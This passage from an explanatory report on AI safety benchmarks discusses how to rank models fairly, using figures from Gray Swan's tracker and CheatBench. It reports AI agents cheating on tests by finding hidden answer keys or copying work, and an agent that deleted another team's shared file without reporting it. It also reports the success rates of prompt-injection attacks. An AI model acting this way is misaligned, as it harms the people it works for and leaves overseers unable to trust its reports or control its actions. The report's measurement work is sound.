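Rankings can also depend on whether score differences are measured in absolute or relative terms. Gautam and colleagues treat a 5-point gap as equally important wherever it occurs, but acknowledge that relative differences may suit some deployments better. Moving from 90 to 95 halves a system's distance from a perfect score, whereas moving from 40 to 45 reduces it by a twelfth. If one model leads by 5 points in a category where both do well, and the other leads by 5 where both do badly, their averages over the two categories are equal, but the first model would rank higher on a relative scale.

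The team recommends that reports give the scores, the gaps between models, the critical rates, the uncertainty, and the names of the judge and auditor, without reducing them to a ranking. This leaves the agency with a harder decision, but a single ranking would only hide that difficulty.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Public leaderboards show how this works with many more models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and a separate score for each of its 17 benchmarks. Three of the models that it added in November 2026 have the following scores, where lower is better:

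| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The order is the same in all three categories, which is some evidence of a general difference between Neon and the two OpenAI models. However, the chemical and biological tests are so alike that they hardly count as separate evidence.

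According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models came close behind. On reward hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, so if Argon and Carbon were among the 20 models in that test, they ranked below models they had beaten on prompt injection.

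That reversal is fragile because Anthropic's models were close behind on prompt injection, and a slightly different set of attacks might have put them first. The name "Gemini" also covers several models with very different scores. The tracker's reward-hacking rates are 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a wider spread than the gap between most developers.

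The lowest ranks in the prompt-injection table are much clearer. Attackers compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nemotron was also the easiest of 24 models for human attackers to break in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% for the most resistant model. The contest supports the result from the fixed test, although it isn't fully independent confirmation because Gray Swan draws on its contests for the attacks in its benchmarks.

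The columns of such a tracker measure different things. The chemical and biological scores are the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, the prompt-injection score is the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 tries, and the reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats without any attacker. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, Argon's 2.3% within 15 attacks would be about 0.16% per attack, and Nemotron's 94.3% would be about 17%. GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% for chemical misuse is thus a far higher rate per attempt than Argon's 2.3% for prompt injection. The order on the chemical and biological tests might also change if attackers had more tries, since iAfrica reports that safeguards in both areas weaken under sustained pressure.

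Averaging each model's available results across all the benchmarks would also score the models on different tests. The misuse tests cover 54 models and the reward-hacking test covers 20. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results, Sol's has nine, and those for the two new Gemini models, Neon and Hydrogen, have eight each.

### How precise the cheating scores are

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the reward-hacking test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

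Repeated runs show how consistently a model behaves in a scenario, but they don't add scenarios. If 25 scenarios were each run five times, and the results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.8, the 125 runs would contain about as much information as 30 independent ones. It is therefore better to calculate the margin of error from the 25 scenarios.

The margin of error is widest when a model always cheats in some scenarios and never in others. On that cautious assumption, and if the models' results are independent, the 59-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.2 has a margin of about 20 points, so it is much too large to be sampling error. The 12-point gap between Flash and Grok 4.7 has a margin of about 27 points, so it may not be a real difference.

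The scores can't support a strict order among the systems with the lowest rates. Astra leads Sol by 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 3.3 points, and a single scenario could account for either gap. Gray Swan is more cautious in its launch statement, where it names a group of five OpenAI and Anthropic models with the lowest rates, from 0.7% to 9.5%.

Gray Swan publishes its results under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders can therefore recalculate a comparison but can't re-run the tests. The company says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model, Nemotron, came last, which is reassuring because a partner biased towards Nvidia would be unlikely to have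 ranked it there.

### A second test of cheating

CheatBench, a separate benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, allows a rare comparison of two teams' rankings of the same behaviour. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek reached 75% and Grok 78%.

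Both tests put Opus 5.5 among the models that cheat least, and a Gemini model and Grok among those that cheat most. Two teams, each using its own tasks, found gaps of dozens of points between these extremes. The order of Gemini and Grok isn't stable, since Grok cheated slightly more on CheatBench and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more on the tracker. IT Brew doesn't specify the model versions for the CheatBench figures it quotes for the two.

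The test results seem to differ most for OpenAI. On the tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate. Only one model on CheatBench scored below 39%, so any OpenAI model in that test must have cheated at least 39% of the time. CheatBench may have tested older OpenAI models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's tracker report dates only from mid-November.

The two teams may also mean different things by cheating. CheatBench tests for shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work, while the tracker also counts agents that cross a boundary, such as the one that deleted the shared file. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb cheating. A model's score could therefore depend on whether the test included such an instruction, and its rank could too if some models follow it more readily than others.

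### Groups instead of ranks

These problems affect large gaps less than small ones, and large gaps are often found at the extremes. Suppose a team tests five chatbots with 100 prompts each and finds failure rates of 3%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 30%. There are ten pairs, so the Bonferroni correction requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. The chatbot at 30% is clearly worse than each of the others, including the one at 12%, where the gap is 18 points and the corrected margin is 16. The largest of the other gaps, 9 points between the best chatbot and the fourth, falls short of its margin of about 10, and the rest fall short too. The team can report that one chatbot is less safe than the other four, but it can't say which of the four is best.

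The last place is reliable because the gap is large. A system that comes first in a close group probably owes part of its position to luck and is likely to lose some of its lead if the audit is repeated.

Such a margin covers only chance variation from sampling prompts, so the team should also check that a gap larger than the margin holds under other judges and auditors. In Zhang's study, DeepSeek stayed in last place under all 12 judge prompts. If a gap doesn't hold, the team should report the two systems as unranked in that category.

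The museum has only two candidates, so it may not need a ranking in every category. If it divides 175 prompts per candidate evenly among seven categories, the 25 in each will probably be too few to separate the candidates in any of them. If its main worry is free tickets, it could use nearly all of the prompts for varied attempts to get one. About 200 per candidate would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a failure rate of 20% and one of 10%.
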